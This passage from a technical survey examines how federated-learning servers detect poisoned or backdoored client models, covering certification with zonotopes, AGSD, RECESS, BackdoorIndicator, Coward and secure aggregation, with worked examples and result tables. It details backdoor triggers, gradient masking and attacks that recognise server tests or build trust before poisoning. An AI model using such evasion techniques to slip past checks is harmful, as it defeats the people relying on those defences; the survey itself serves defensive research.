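Clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 83% throughout. In every row, attackers made up a larger share of the clients (12.5% or 25%) than the server trimmed from each end, so the results don't contradict the trimmed mean's guarantee. But they show how much robustness a model can lose when the server slightly underestimates the number of attackers. The full median mostly worked as long as attackers were a minority, with a slight loss of robustness.

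Robust accuracy can also fall without an attack. Making adversarial examples takes a lot of computation, and some devices may not be able to do it. In one comparison with no attacker, only 15 of the 40 clients could make them, although the total number of examples stayed about the same. Robust accuracy was 14% lower under the trimmed mean and 20% lower under the median than when all clients contributed equally.

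### Bounding every permitted change at once

PGD tries only some of the permitted changes to an image, so it can miss harmful ones. Certification instead tries to prove that no permitted change alters the model's answer. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, proposed that servers use it to catch tampering that PGD misses. For an image $x$ that the model $f$ assigns to class $T$, the server tries to prove that

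$$\arg\max f(x') = T \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

in other words, that the answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

Because the server can't run the model on every such image, it uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, to pass a single shape containing all of them through the network, layer by layer. If the right class has the highest score everywhere in the final shape, the proof is complete.

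The shapes in this defence are zonotopes, which consist of a centre and a list of error terms. The paper explains them with a toy network. Two inputs can each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, which gives

$$x_1 = 0.25 + 0.25\,\varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.25 + 0.25\,\varepsilon_2,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ can each take any value from −1 to 1. A layer whose weights have the rows (2, 1) and (1, −1) produces

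$$x_3 = 2x_1 + x_2 = 0.75 + 0.5\,\varepsilon_1 + 0.25\,\varepsilon_2,$$
$$x_4 = x_1 - x_2 = 0.25\,\varepsilon_1 - 0.25\,\varepsilon_2.$$

So $x_3$ lies between 0 and 1.5, and $x_4$ between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose that $x_3$ is the score of the right class and $x_4$ the score of a wrong one. A server that remembered only these two intervals would have to allow for the lowest $x_3$ together with the highest $x_4$, and could say only that $x_3 - x_4$ lies between −0.5 and 2. That leaves open the possibility that the wrong class wins. But both outputs depend on the same inputs, and the zonotope keeps track of this through the shared error terms:

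$$x_3 - x_4 = 0.75 + 0.25\,\varepsilon_1 + 0.5\,\varepsilon_2,$$

which lies between 0 and 1.5. The wrong class can therefore never beat the right one, although the two tie when both inputs are 0.

Zonotopes lose precision at the next step, where a typical network applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves $x_3$ alone, but $x_4$ may be positive or negative, and no zonotope can represent both cases exactly. The method encloses them in a slightly larger shape with a new error term:

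$$x_6 = 0.5\,x_4 + 0.125 + 0.125\,\varepsilon_3.$$

This shape includes values down to −0.25, which a ReLU can't produce. The difference $x_3 - x_6$ now has a lower bound of −0.25, even though its true minimum is still 0, so the server can no longer prove that the right class wins. Each ReLU in a real network can loosen the bound in this way. A certificate therefore rules out a harmful change, but failing to get one doesn't mean that such a change exists.

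### Accepting or skipping a round

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and the server can certify. Because slack often pushes it to zero, the defence also uses a certifiable loss. For the right class $y$ and every other class $q$ with score $z_q$, this is

$$L = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{q \neq y}\,(z_q - z_y)\Big),$$

evaluated at the worst point that the bounds allow. It measures how far a wrong class might get ahead. In the toy example, the loss is 0 before the ReLU and 0.25 after it, and it would have been 0.5 with separate intervals before the ReLU.

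In each round, the server takes the following steps:

1. It combines the clients' updates with the median.
2. It measures the resulting model's clean accuracy, robust accuracy under PGD, certified accuracy and average certifiable loss on held-out data.
3. It accepts the model if each kind of accuracy is at least 90% of its value in the previous round and the certifiable loss has changed by at most 10%.
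4. Otherwise it skips the round.

Skipping a round also discards the honest clients' updates. If the server applies the loss rule in both directions, it will also reject a round that improves the loss by more than 10%. Such a rule suits a model that has nearly finished training.

Zizzo and colleagues tested the defence with 500 clients, 175 of them malicious, and drew five per round. With these numbers, attackers are a majority, and so can override the median, in about 23.5% of rounds. The attackers waited until the model had nearly converged and at least three of them were in the same round, then submitted either a masked model or one with a backdoor. The backdoor's trigger was a faint pattern of vertical stripes that changed pixels by less than the limit used in adversarial training. That limit was 0.25 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

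| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Certified accuracy, small changes | Certifiable loss, small changes | Certifiable loss, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, honest | 98.8% | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0.15 | 33 |
| MNIST, masked | 97.2% | 95.2% | 0% | 8,500 | 44,000 |
| MNIST, backdoored | 98.8% | 94.1% | 0% | 51 | 202 |
| CIFAR-10, honest | 72.7% | 40.2% | 60% | 0.13 | 5,400 |
| CIFAR-10, masked | 78.4% | 44.2% | 0% | 2.1 million | 370 million |
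| CIFAR-10, backdoored | 74.7% | 32.5% | 41% | 1.14 | 15,000 |

"Small changes" means 0.1 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. At the full limit, the server couldn't certify any images for any model, including the honest ones.

The MNIST results strongly support certification. Both tampered models did better than the honest one under PGD, but their certified accuracy fell from 91.4% to zero. An image with a small enough backdoor trigger is an adversarial example, and PGD evidently missed it on most images. The certifiable loss also separates the models, though the masked model's loss is enormous partly because the loss is a difference between scores and grows when the scores are large.

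The evidence from the CIFAR-10 backdoor is weaker. Certified accuracy was 41% instead of 60%, but the server computed it on only 100 images, so the difference is 19 images. The certificate covers pixel changes of up to 1/255, while the trigger changed pixels by up to 6/255, so the lower accuracy is a side effect of the tampering rather than a direct detection of the backdoor. The server also didn't need certification to flag this model. If the honest model represents the previous round, the 90% rule requires a robust accuracy of at least 36.2% under ordinary PGD, and the backdoored model scored 32.5%.

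Zizzo and colleagues don't report how often honest rounds would fail the checks. That matters most for CIFAR-10, where a drop from 60 certified images to 53 would cause a round to be skipped.

### An attacker who knows the certification images

An attacker can't make a correct certificate false. But certification is slow, so the server can check only a limited number of images. An attacker who knows which ones could try to make the model certifiable on those images and weak everywhere else. Zizzo and colleagues gave their attacker this knowledge, along with all the other data the server used for its checks.

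The result depended on what the server measured. If it checked only certified accuracy on MNIST for changes up to 0.1, the attacker could pass the check and keep the model weak against changes of 0.25. The model did become more robust to smaller changes, including on images outside the server's set, so the check protected it, but only up to about the size of change it certified.

The full defence also compared the certifiable loss at 0.25, which was much harder to imitate. The attacker succeeded with small numbers of images, but with 500 the attack found no solution after 72 hours of computation, and the server used 1,000. As the number of images rose, the models that matched the honest loss also became more robust in general, which defeated the purpose of the attack. On CIFAR-10 the attacker never got a working model. A backdoor didn't help either, because training the model to pass the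 check removed it.

This test gave the attacker an advantage that most real attackers would lack, since a server could keep its certification images secret or change them every round. But it only shows that one method of attack failed on small networks within a certain time. A model might still pass the check on 1,000 images and remain weak on others. Zizzo and colleagues suggested that the CIFAR-10 network was too small to meet both of the attacker's goals and that a larger one might meet them.

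### Tampering that a certificate doesn't cover

A certificate describes a model's behaviour near particular images, not how the model was produced, so it can't reliably show whether someone tampered with it. The untampered MNIST model had a certified accuracy of zero at 0.25, while a tampered model can be perfectly stable near every image the server checks.

Backdoors whose triggers exceed the test's limit on pixel changes are the clearest case. A white patch on a dark part of an image changes some pixels by nearly 1, which is four times the limit for MNIST and about 30 times the limit for CIFAR-10. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor for green cars needs no pixel changes. If the server's held-out data had no green cars, the server could certify every car in it as a car, and the model would still label green cars as birds. Adding green cars would help, but the server would have to guess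 that the attacker had chosen them.

The test can also miss slow drift, because the acceptance rule compares each round only with the one before and allows a loss of up to 10% each time. Starting from 92% robust accuracy, a model could pass the accuracy check in ten successive rounds and end at $92\% \times 0.9^{10} \approx 32\%$. After 20 rounds it could be at 11%. Zizzo and colleagues were aware of this and assumed that attackers join at random and can't coordinate over several rounds. That assumption is reasonable for millions of phones, but much less so for a group of hospitals that all take part in every round.

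Kim and colleagues tested gradual attacks that lowered robust accuracy over 20 rounds. If robust accuracy began near 42.7%, a fall to 1.1% means an average relative loss of about 17% per round, which the rule would catch. A fall to 12.0% means about 6% per round, which could pass if it were spread evenly. The check on certifiable loss might still detect the slower attack, but Kim and colleagues didn't run their attack against the certified defence. A server could close much of this gap by comparing each model with the best earlier round instead of the latest one. It would then have to decide what to do when robustness falls for an innocent reason, such as a change in which clients have the computing power for adversarial training.

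### How far certification scales

The networks in these experiments were small even for 2021. Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, now compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem. The competition's image classifiers for CIFAR-100 have 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. Its vision transformers, which use the same type of architecture as most recent large models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 because their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. One network has 138 million weights, but the competition includes only 18 problems for it, and some of those allow changes to only one pixel.

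Time is a serious constraint for a server that must repeat the check every round. The competition allows 100 seconds per image for the CIFAR-100 networks. At that rate, checking 1,000 images could take up to 28 hours, and doing so for 500 rounds could take more than a year and a half on one machine. But the competition's problems are deliberately hard, and a server could use quicker, looser bounds or more machines. The tools may also improve quickly. The 2026 runner-up was a new verifier that its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

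Verifiers can also be wrong. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) included a benchmark of networks with hidden counterexamples that PGD tends to miss. Every problem in it has a counterexample, so any tool that reports a proof of robustness has made a mistake. Across the main track, the organisers marked five results from NeuralSAT and two from CORA, both established verifiers, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. With a small numerical tolerance, the totals rose to 17 and 20.

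Rounding causes some of these disputes. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one type of hardware and failed on another. The organisers tightened their rules in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases remain, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round. This matters for tampering because a malicious client chooses the weights, and gradient masking already exploits rounding.

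Other types of certificate work for much larger models. In randomized smoothing, the server runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer. If a share $p$ of noisy copies gives the top answer and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then after any change of total length $r$ the share is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.14$, this gives 84%, so the majority can't change. The method needs no knowledge of the network's structure, but it takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used 2,000 runs per image to reach 56.1% certified accuracy at that radius on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote and not to the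 original model, so the server would have to deploy the noisy version as well.

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a substitute that needs less computation, with only one run for the certification step. It limits the average rate of wrong approvals, to 5% in their main example, but loses the guarantee for each individual image. They tune it to a particular model, so a server using it would have to retune it for every new global model.

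Another approach is to build a network whose scores can't change much when the input changes slightly. If the gap between the top score and any other score can change by at most $K$ times the size of a change to the input, a lead of $m$ over the nearest rival is safe against any change smaller than $m/K$. The server needs only one run per image to check this. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion weights. Its best ImageNet results were 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, and 22.4% at a radius of 1. The clean accuracy of these models was only 57.0% and 41.0%, respectively.

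This needs a purpose-built architecture with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve vector lengths. Hu and colleagues point out that directly averaging such matrices breaks their orthogonality. Federated averaging would do this in every round, so a federated version would need an extra step to restore orthogonality.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) certifies the internal representations of an already trained network. It reports higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than all the earlier methods it was compared with, except those that first clean up the image with a diffusion model. Its method ran 9 to 12 times faster than the best of those diffusion-based methods.

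The radii in the ImageNet results for smoothing and *LipNeXt* are small compared with a typical backdoor trigger. Each radius limits the total length of the change over all pixels. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, for a length of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, so even the larger radius of 1 doesn't cover a one-pixel trigger of this kind.

### Certification in later federated learning

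Federated learning researchers have also used certification without trying to detect tampering. *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Goldhahn and colleagues, 2021) combined smoothing with federated adversarial training and produced models as robust as centrally trained ones. *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) found that federated averaging produced more accurate and more certifiably robust models than clients could train alone. Both studies certify a model against altered inputs after training, but neither uses changes in the certificates during training as a warning sign.

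Even in federated adversarial training, most methods assume that no clients are malicious, according to *Lorica* (2025), which does allow for them. Some researchers instead certify the training process by proving a limit on what a given number of malicious clients can do to the model. This is closer to a guarantee against tampering, but it can require a lot of computation. Zizzo and colleagues mention one such method that covers any type of attack but requires a strict limit on the number of malicious clients and the training of hundreds of models in parallel.

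## Can probing each submitted model expose a backdoor?

A robustness test on the global model can't identify the client that corrupted it. A server that sees individual updates can instead reconstruct each client's model by adding that client's update to the weights the server sent out, then examine the models separately. It can also change what it sends to clients and see how they respond.

### Where perturbed images end up

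In Zizzo and colleagues' tests on MNIST, a backdoored model made slightly fewer errors under PGD than an honest one, so counting errors can miss a backdoor. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2024) examines which wrong answers the model gives. It reports a test in which the one-step fast gradient sign method was applied to 500 pictures from GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, and the perturbed pictures were given to clean and backdoored networks. The backdoored networks put far more of these pictures in the attacker's chosen class, and with more confidence. Both effects grew with the strength of the backdoor.

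This is likely because backdoor training teaches a network to let one small pattern outweigh everything else in a picture. A small change can then move almost any picture into the attacker's class, and adversarial attacks tend to find such changes.

Earlier detectors, such as TrojanNet Detector, also used perturbations, but they examined finished models. In federated learning a backdoor builds up over many rounds, and a single early submission may contain only a faint version of it. Ali and colleagues' defence, AGSD, therefore compares the clients in a round with one another and keeps a record of each:

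1. The server scales all the updates to their median length and averages them into a provisional model. If attackers took part, this model contains some of their backdoor.
2. It sorts the updates into two clusters, using their differences from both the provisional model and the previous global model.
3. It makes adversarial versions of its held-out images by attacking the provisional model. The attack looks for changes that produce wrong answers and also the same answer for different images, which steers it towards any backdoor. The server runs every client's model on these images, computes a trust index for each client, and keeps the cluster with the higher average, even if it is the smaller one.
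4. It updates a running trust history for each client. Only clients in the chosen cluster with a positive history contribute to the new global model.

The trust index combines two measurements. The spread $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the answers that client $i$'s model gives. With ten classes, it is 0.3 if the perturbed images fall equally into all of them and 0 if they all fall into one. The confidence $\eta_i$ is the highest average probability that the model gives to any class. The index is

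$$\gamma_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i(\sigma) - e^{-W}\,\mathrm{softmax}_i(\eta), \qquad W = \frac{\max s - \min s}{\mathrm{mean}\, s - \min s},$$

where softmax turns the clients' values into positive shares that add up to 1, and $s$ stands for the shares computed from $\sigma$.

Suppose two honest models each have a spread of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.1, and two backdoored models each have a spread of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.8. The spread shares are 0.275 for each honest model and 0.225 for each backdoored one, and the confidence shares are 0.166 and 0.334, respectively. Then $W = 2$ and $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, so the honest models each have an index of about 0.25 and the backdoored ones about 0.18.

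By the printed formula, $W$ is never below 1, because a maximum can't be smaller than a mean. Confidence therefore counts at most $e^{-1}$, or 37%, as much as spread, even when all the spreads are similar. Ali and colleagues meant confidence to dominate in that case, because they expected $W$ to be close to zero.

The trust history increases by $\gamma_i/\max\gamma$ for a client in the chosen cluster and decreases by $1 - \gamma_i/\max\gamma$ for one in the rejected cluster. In the example, the honest clients gain 1 each and the backdoored ones lose 0.29 each. An honest client placed in the rejected cluster loses almost nothing if its index is close to the maximum.

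### How well AGSD worked

The main tests had 100 clients, 45 of them malicious, and the server drew 10 per round. Attackers therefore outnumber honest clients in about a quarter of rounds, which defeats any method that trusts the larger cluster. Each attacker poisoned a quarter of its images. The server held 50 images, at most 0.1% of the training data. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The IBA attack keeps the corrupted model close to an honest one. The FLAME defence discards updates that point in unusual directions, shrinks long ones and adds noise.

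| Method | Visible trigger | Invisible trigger | Neurotoxin | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 97% | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| MultiKrum | 29% | 3% | 97% | 6% |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 98% | 71% | 75% |
| FLAME | 89% | 50% | 90% | 42% |
| AGSD, held-out images from the task | 6% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| AGSD, unrelated images | 7% | 2% | 4% | 6% |

On MNIST, AGSD kept the success rate of all four attacks at 0%, while the visible trigger, the invisible trigger and IBA succeeded 100% of the time against every other defence. On GTSRB, no attack succeeded more than 8% of the time against AGSD. The MultiKrum model classified only 1% of clean GTSRB images correctly, so Neurotoxin's lower success rate against it, 1%, is little evidence of a better defence.

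AGSD lowered accuracy by up to 3 percentage points when nobody attacked. Under attack, it was up to 5 points less accurate than the most accurate alternative. A round on GTSRB took about five times as long.

The results with unrelated images matter most for practical use, since a federated server often has no data from the task. Ali and colleagues tested traffic-sign models with CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, and attacks still succeeded at most 2% of the time. They conjecture that the bias towards the attacker's class comes from the backdoor and doesn't depend on the model's training data.

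AGSD did much worse when clients had very different data. In one GTSRB test, 70% of the images of a given class went to one group of clients. AGSD's accuracy fell to 9% when the server used traffic-sign images and to 54% when it used unrelated ones. With the unrelated images, the backdoor also worked 45% of the time. MultiKrum and FLAME kept accuracy above 90%, but their models were also unusable because the backdoor worked at least 96% of the time.

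### Attacks designed to pass the perturbation test

Ali and colleagues also tested several attacks designed to evade AGSD, all on GTSRB. Two of them give good evidence for the defence. The first trains the backdoor with softened labels to make the model less overconfident. Its success rate was usually 100% against plain averaging but never more than 7% against AGSD. The second repeatedly pulls the backdoored model back towards a clean one that the attacker trains alongside it. Its success rate was 100% against plain averaging, MultiKrum and FLAME, but at most 1% against AGSD.

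The most direct way to evade AGSD is adversarial training, because a model that resists the fast gradient sign method may not show the bias that reveals a backdoor. This attack failed completely against AGSD, but it also failed without any defence. Under plain averaging, it produced a global model with 21% accuracy and a 20% attack success rate. The test therefore provides little evidence of how AGSD would perform against an attacker who can make adversarial training work. It also doesn't show how well AGSD would work in federated adversarial training, where even the honest models resist the perturbations AGSD relies on.

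Attackers may also behave honestly at first to build a good history. In one experiment they did so for 30 rounds, and their trust index dropped as soon as they began sending backdoored models. In another run, the backdoored models had a higher trust index than the clean ones for a few rounds near round 80. The trust history kept the backdoored models out of the global model, but the server also rejected the clean models in those rounds because it had chosen the wrong cluster.

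### Sending a client its own update

*RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) describes a method that tests how a client responds to a message from the server. It was designed for untargeted attacks rather than backdoors. Its main attraction is that it tries to distinguish attackers from honest clients whose data is unusual.

Instead of sending out new weights, a server can send the combined update from the last round and let each client apply it. In a test round, the server sends each client a different, made-up update:

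1. It takes the client's own last update, scales it to length 1, and adds noise to the first tenth of its values until the cosine similarity with the original reaches a set threshold, 0.95 in the experiments.
2. It sends the result to the client as if it were the combined update.
3. The client applies it, trains as usual and replies with a new update.
4. The server compares the reply with what it sent.

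Suppose an honest client has mostly pictures of kangaroos, so its unusual updates keep pulling the model towards kangaroos. If the server sends back a slightly altered copy of the client's last update, the model moves a little in that direction. The client's next update should still point in roughly the same direction because its data haven't changed. Yan and colleagues consider attackers who compute their updates from other clients' updates to do as much damage as possible. Those updates aren't based on fixed data, so they can vary widely from one round to the next.

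FLDetector also compares clients with their own past, but it only observes them. RECESS chooses the step that each client takes before replying. For a test update $g^t$ and a reply $g$, the server computes the abnormality

$$\alpha = -\frac{\cos(g^t, g)}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

The abnormality is negative when a reply points broadly the same way as the test and positive when it points the opposite way. Dividing by the reply's length is supposed to make large replies more suspicious, but it does so only when the reply points the same way as the test. At a cosine similarity of −0.5, a reply of length 1 has an abnormality of 0.5, while one of length 10 has only 0.05. An attacker whose reply points the opposite way can therefore look less abnormal by sending a larger update.

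Each client starts with a trust score of 1 and loses $0.1\,\alpha$ at each failed test. The server excludes a client whose score reaches zero. Until then, the client's weight is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so the penalty is mild. A client whose score has fallen to 0.1 still has 41% of the weight of one with a full score. The score can rise again only after a long run of good behaviour, such as ten rounds in a row.

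Yan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients. A fifth of the clients were malicious and could see the honest updates. The table shows the global model's accuracy. The attacker optimises the tailored attack for the server's aggregation rule. FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes from its own clean data, and DnC checks for outliers along the direction in which updates vary most.

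| Method | No attack | LIE | Min-Max | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 66.1% | 64.4% | 37.1% | 22.8% |
| Median | 65.8% | 62.4% | 27.2% | 29.7% |
| FLTrust | 63.4% | 61.9% | 52.3% | 46.4% |
| DnC | 64.1% | 60.5% | 55.8% | 46.1% |
| RECESS | 65.5% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.4% |

RECESS performed best by a wide margin against the two stronger attacks, but not against LIE. It also held up better than the trimmed mean, FLTrust and DnC as Yan and colleagues made the clients' data more heterogeneous, which supports the argument about honest outliers.

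### When an attacker recognises the test

A client can often guess that it is being tested, because the server's message closely resembles the client's own last update. Yan and colleagues simulated an attacker who uses the clients it controls to estimate the true combined update. The attacker compares the message with that estimate and with its own last update, and poisons only when it thinks it isn't being tested. Yan and colleagues conclude that this strategy has little effect on the final model, but their results support that only when the server tests often. The table shows accuracy on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, when the attacker can see the honest updates. Test frequency is on the paper's own scale.

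| Test frequency | Ordinary attack | Attacker who tries to spot tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.8% | 24.8% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 34.6% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 68.5% |
| 100 | 81.1% | 78.2% |
| 200 | 81.1% | 80.1% |

Accuracy without an attack was about 82%. Frequent testing therefore works, but it takes time because the server pauses normal training to run each test.

The reasoning behind RECESS applies poorly to backdoors. A client that trains normally on poisoned images has fixed data, just as an honest outlier does, so its updates should keep pointing in a consistent direction. Yan and colleagues suggest that RECESS could handle such clients with additional strategies. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) similarly object that detection with scaled and perturbed gradients relies on the attacker trying to reduce accuracy, which a backdoor doesn't do. They add that comparing gradients can still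 be unreliable when clients have different data.

### Planting a task that a backdoor keeps alive

Li and Dai (2024) designed *BackdoorIndicator* from the start as a test for backdoors. It relies on an effect they found when they planted two backdoors in the same network, one after the other. The first made the network misclassify cars in front of vertically striped walls. Once they stopped training this backdoor, ordinary training gradually erased it, but it survived if they then trained a second backdoor with a different trigger and the same target class.

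Li and Dai's explanation is that both triggers produce images unlike the normal examples of the target class. Training on the second trigger teaches the network again that strange images belong in that class, which also preserves the first backdoor. They caution that this may not hold for every pair of backdoors.

The server can use this by planting a harmless backdoor of its own and checking whose training preserves it:

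1. It collects about 800 images unrelated to the task, known as out-of-distribution images. For a CIFAR-10 model, these could come from CIFAR-100. It gives each a random label from the task's own classes, since it doesn't know which class an attacker will target.
2. At the start of each round, it briefly trains the global model on these images, with a penalty for moving too far from the original weights, and sends the result to the clients.
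3. When the clients' models come back, it computes the share of the planted images in each class that the model still labels as planted.
4. If the highest share exceeds 95%, it rejects the model and takes that class to be the attacker's target.

The server also has to correct for batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals using running averages of recent data. These averages shift as training moves between planted images and real ones. This shift can hide the effect, so the server saves the averages after planting and restores them for the check.

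In the main tests, the server drew 10 of 100 clients per round, and the clients' data differed strongly. BackdoorIndicator did best against a simple pixel trigger late in training, where it caught 99.2% of malicious updates and wrongly rejected 15.0% of honest ones. If one of the ten clients in a round is malicious, it wrongly rejects about 1.35 honest clients for each attacker it catches. The attack success rate was 15.5%, compared with 78.3% without a defence.

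In the same test, FLAME raised the attack success rate to 88.1%, higher than with no defense. It caught only 1.6% of the malicious updates but rejected 44% of the honest ones. A detector with many false alarms can waste honest participants' work and also help the attacker, because removing four of nine honest updates from a round raises the attacker's share of the average from a tenth to a sixth.

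BackdoorIndicator was weaker early in training. When Chameleon, an attack designed to make backdoors last, began planting the striped-wall car backdoor in round 400, BackdoorIndicator caught only 16.8% of malicious updates while rejecting 24.6% of honest ones. Li and Dai point out that backdoors are also harder to plant at that stage, and the attack success rate stayed at 19.6%.

The choice of planted images mostly affected false alarms. In one set of tests, the server wrongly rejected 22.4% of honest updates when it used 800 CIFAR-100 images, 41.3% when it used random noise, and 53.2% when it used only 100 CIFAR-100 images.

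### Retests of BackdoorIndicator

Li and colleagues retested BackdoorIndicator while developing Coward, a rival method. Across three datasets and three degrees of heterogeneity, BackdoorIndicator caught 76–99% of malicious updates but also rejected 23–58% of honest ones.

They traced the false alarms to the fact that neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to some class with high confidence. Suppose an honest client has mostly pictures of ships, and after training its model labels almost any strange image "ship". Its answers will then match the planted label on nearly all the images planted as "ship". The server looks only at the class with the highest share of matches, so it rejects the client. Some honest models came close to the 95% limit or exceeded it even when the server hadn't planted anything. Planting random labels made the problem worse, and the favoured class changed unpredictably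 from round to round.

The retest agrees with the original results on one dataset but not on another. For CIFAR-10 with planted images from CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 14.2%, close to Li and Dai's best result. For CIFAR-100 with planted images from CIFAR-10, they measured 44.6%, against 15.8% in the original paper. Other settings also differed, so the original figure isn't necessarily wrong, but the retest shows that a server can't count on a rate that low.

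Coward reverses the test by rejecting models that have lost a backdoor the server planted. The server again trains the model on unrelated images, but gives each type of image a fixed label and adds a trigger that makes the model assign some of them to one chosen class. A later backdoor aimed at a different class tends to overwrite this one. Confident answers on unfamiliar images no longer automatically make an honest client look malicious. In the same comparison, Coward caught 98–100% of malicious updates and rejected 1.6–9.6% of honest ones.

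This reversed approach could miss an attacker whose target happens to be the server's chosen class. Li and colleagues observe that backdoors aimed at the same class tend to support each other, so such an attacker might not erase the planted trigger. In their main tests the two classes differed. They also tested an attacker who guessed the server's class each round and planted a matching trigger to preserve the server's. Detection fell from 100% to 62.5%, but the attack success rate reached only 22.9%, apparently because the extra trigger interfered with the attacker's own backdoor.

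Li and Dai themselves moved away from detection. *TrojanDam* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested BackdoorIndicator against a single attacker per round for 600 rounds, starting in round 430. With standard triggers, the final attack success rate ranged from 0.8% to 52%. PFedBA, which adjusts the trigger during training, reached 96.6% after only 100 rounds.

Part of the reason is that missed updates add up. A detector that catches 90% of malicious updates still lets through about 60 in 600 rounds. The attacker can also train at a higher learning rate, so that each step changes the model more. In one heterogeneous setting, raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.04 increased the attack success rate from 43% to 80%. The larger steps erased the planted task and the evidence it provided.

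TrojanDam has the server train the global model on fresh, unrelated images every round, to occupy the parts of the network that ordinary training rarely changes and that backdoors tend to use. With this defense, standard triggers succeeded 1–23% of the time and PFedBA 36%. The server can't identify the attacker this way, and the model loses some accuracy. In one series of tests, it scored 86.7% with the largest set of planted images, compared with 90.2% for TrojanDam without an attacker.

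### What the server must have and see

The methods make different demands on the server and the clients.

| Method | Extra data | Change to what clients receive | Must clients return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGSD | About 50 labelled images, or unrelated ones | None | Yes, to build a trust history |
| RECESS | None | A different test update for each client | Yes, because the test uses the client's last update |
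| BackdoorIndicator | About 800 unrelated images | A planted task in every round | No |

Of the three, only BackdoorIndicator suits phones that may take part just once. Yan and colleagues argue that attackers can't spend rounds building trust because real clients often take part only once. But then the server has no earlier update to build a test from either. Their cross-device experiment avoided this problem by drawing 10 updates per round from a small pool of clients, so the same clients kept coming back.

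RECESS also requires clients to accept messages that differ between clients. Clients that compare the messages they receive to guard against a compromised server would notice the test.

BackdoorIndicator works only if honest training erases the planted task and malicious training preserves it. An honest client with very little data might change the model so little that the planted task survives, and the server would then reject that client's model.

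Secure aggregation rules out all three methods unless someone other than the server does the checking.

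## Can contributions be checked when the server may not see them?

Every method that compares or probes updates needs access to each one individually. Many federated systems prevent this because an update can reveal the private data used to compute it.

### What an update reveals

Suppose a client trains on one example, and part of its network multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, then sums the results and a constant $b$. Let $\delta$ be the rate at which the error changes with this total. Then the gradient is $\delta x_j$ for $w_j$ and $\delta$ for $b$. Anyone who sees both gradients can divide the first by the second to recover $x_j$ exactly, as long as $\delta$ isn't zero. Training on many examples mixes their gradients, which makes recovering the inputs harder but not always impossible.

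Text can leak more simply. In the word-prediction model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, 94% of the weights were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. Each client changed only the embeddings of words in its own text, so its update revealed which words that text contained.

Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. In the following example with three clients, arithmetic wraps around at 100, and results from 50 to 99 stand for negative numbers (98 means −2).

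| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +40 (with B), +75 (with C) | 18 |
| B | 5 | −40 (with A), +18 (with C) | 83 |
| C | −2 | −75 (with A), −18 (with B) | 5 |

The numbers sent add up to 106, which wraps around to 6, the true sum of 3, 5 and −2. But the server can't tell what A's update was, because with the right masks any update could have produced 18. Real systems use a far larger range and a separate mask for every weight. Clients also store pieces of their secrets with one another, so the server can remove leftover masks if one drops out.

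The masks also hide tampering. If C's update is −40 instead of −2, C sends 67 instead of 5, and both look like random numbers. The sum changes from 6 to −32, but the server can't tell who changed it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that it is "provably impossible" to detect anomalies in individual submissions unless the protocol includes the detection. This follows from the privacy guarantee, because a server that can see only the sum of the updates can't tell that one of them was strange. They called adding detection securely and efficiently a difficult open problem. Running an existing rule in secret may not preserve privacy. Krum, for example, outputs a single client's update, so its result would expose that client.

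The argument doesn't rule out checks on the sum, which the server still sees. It also doesn't rule out protocols that inspect updates without revealing them to the server, or that require clients to prove facts about their updates.

### Clients vote on the combined model

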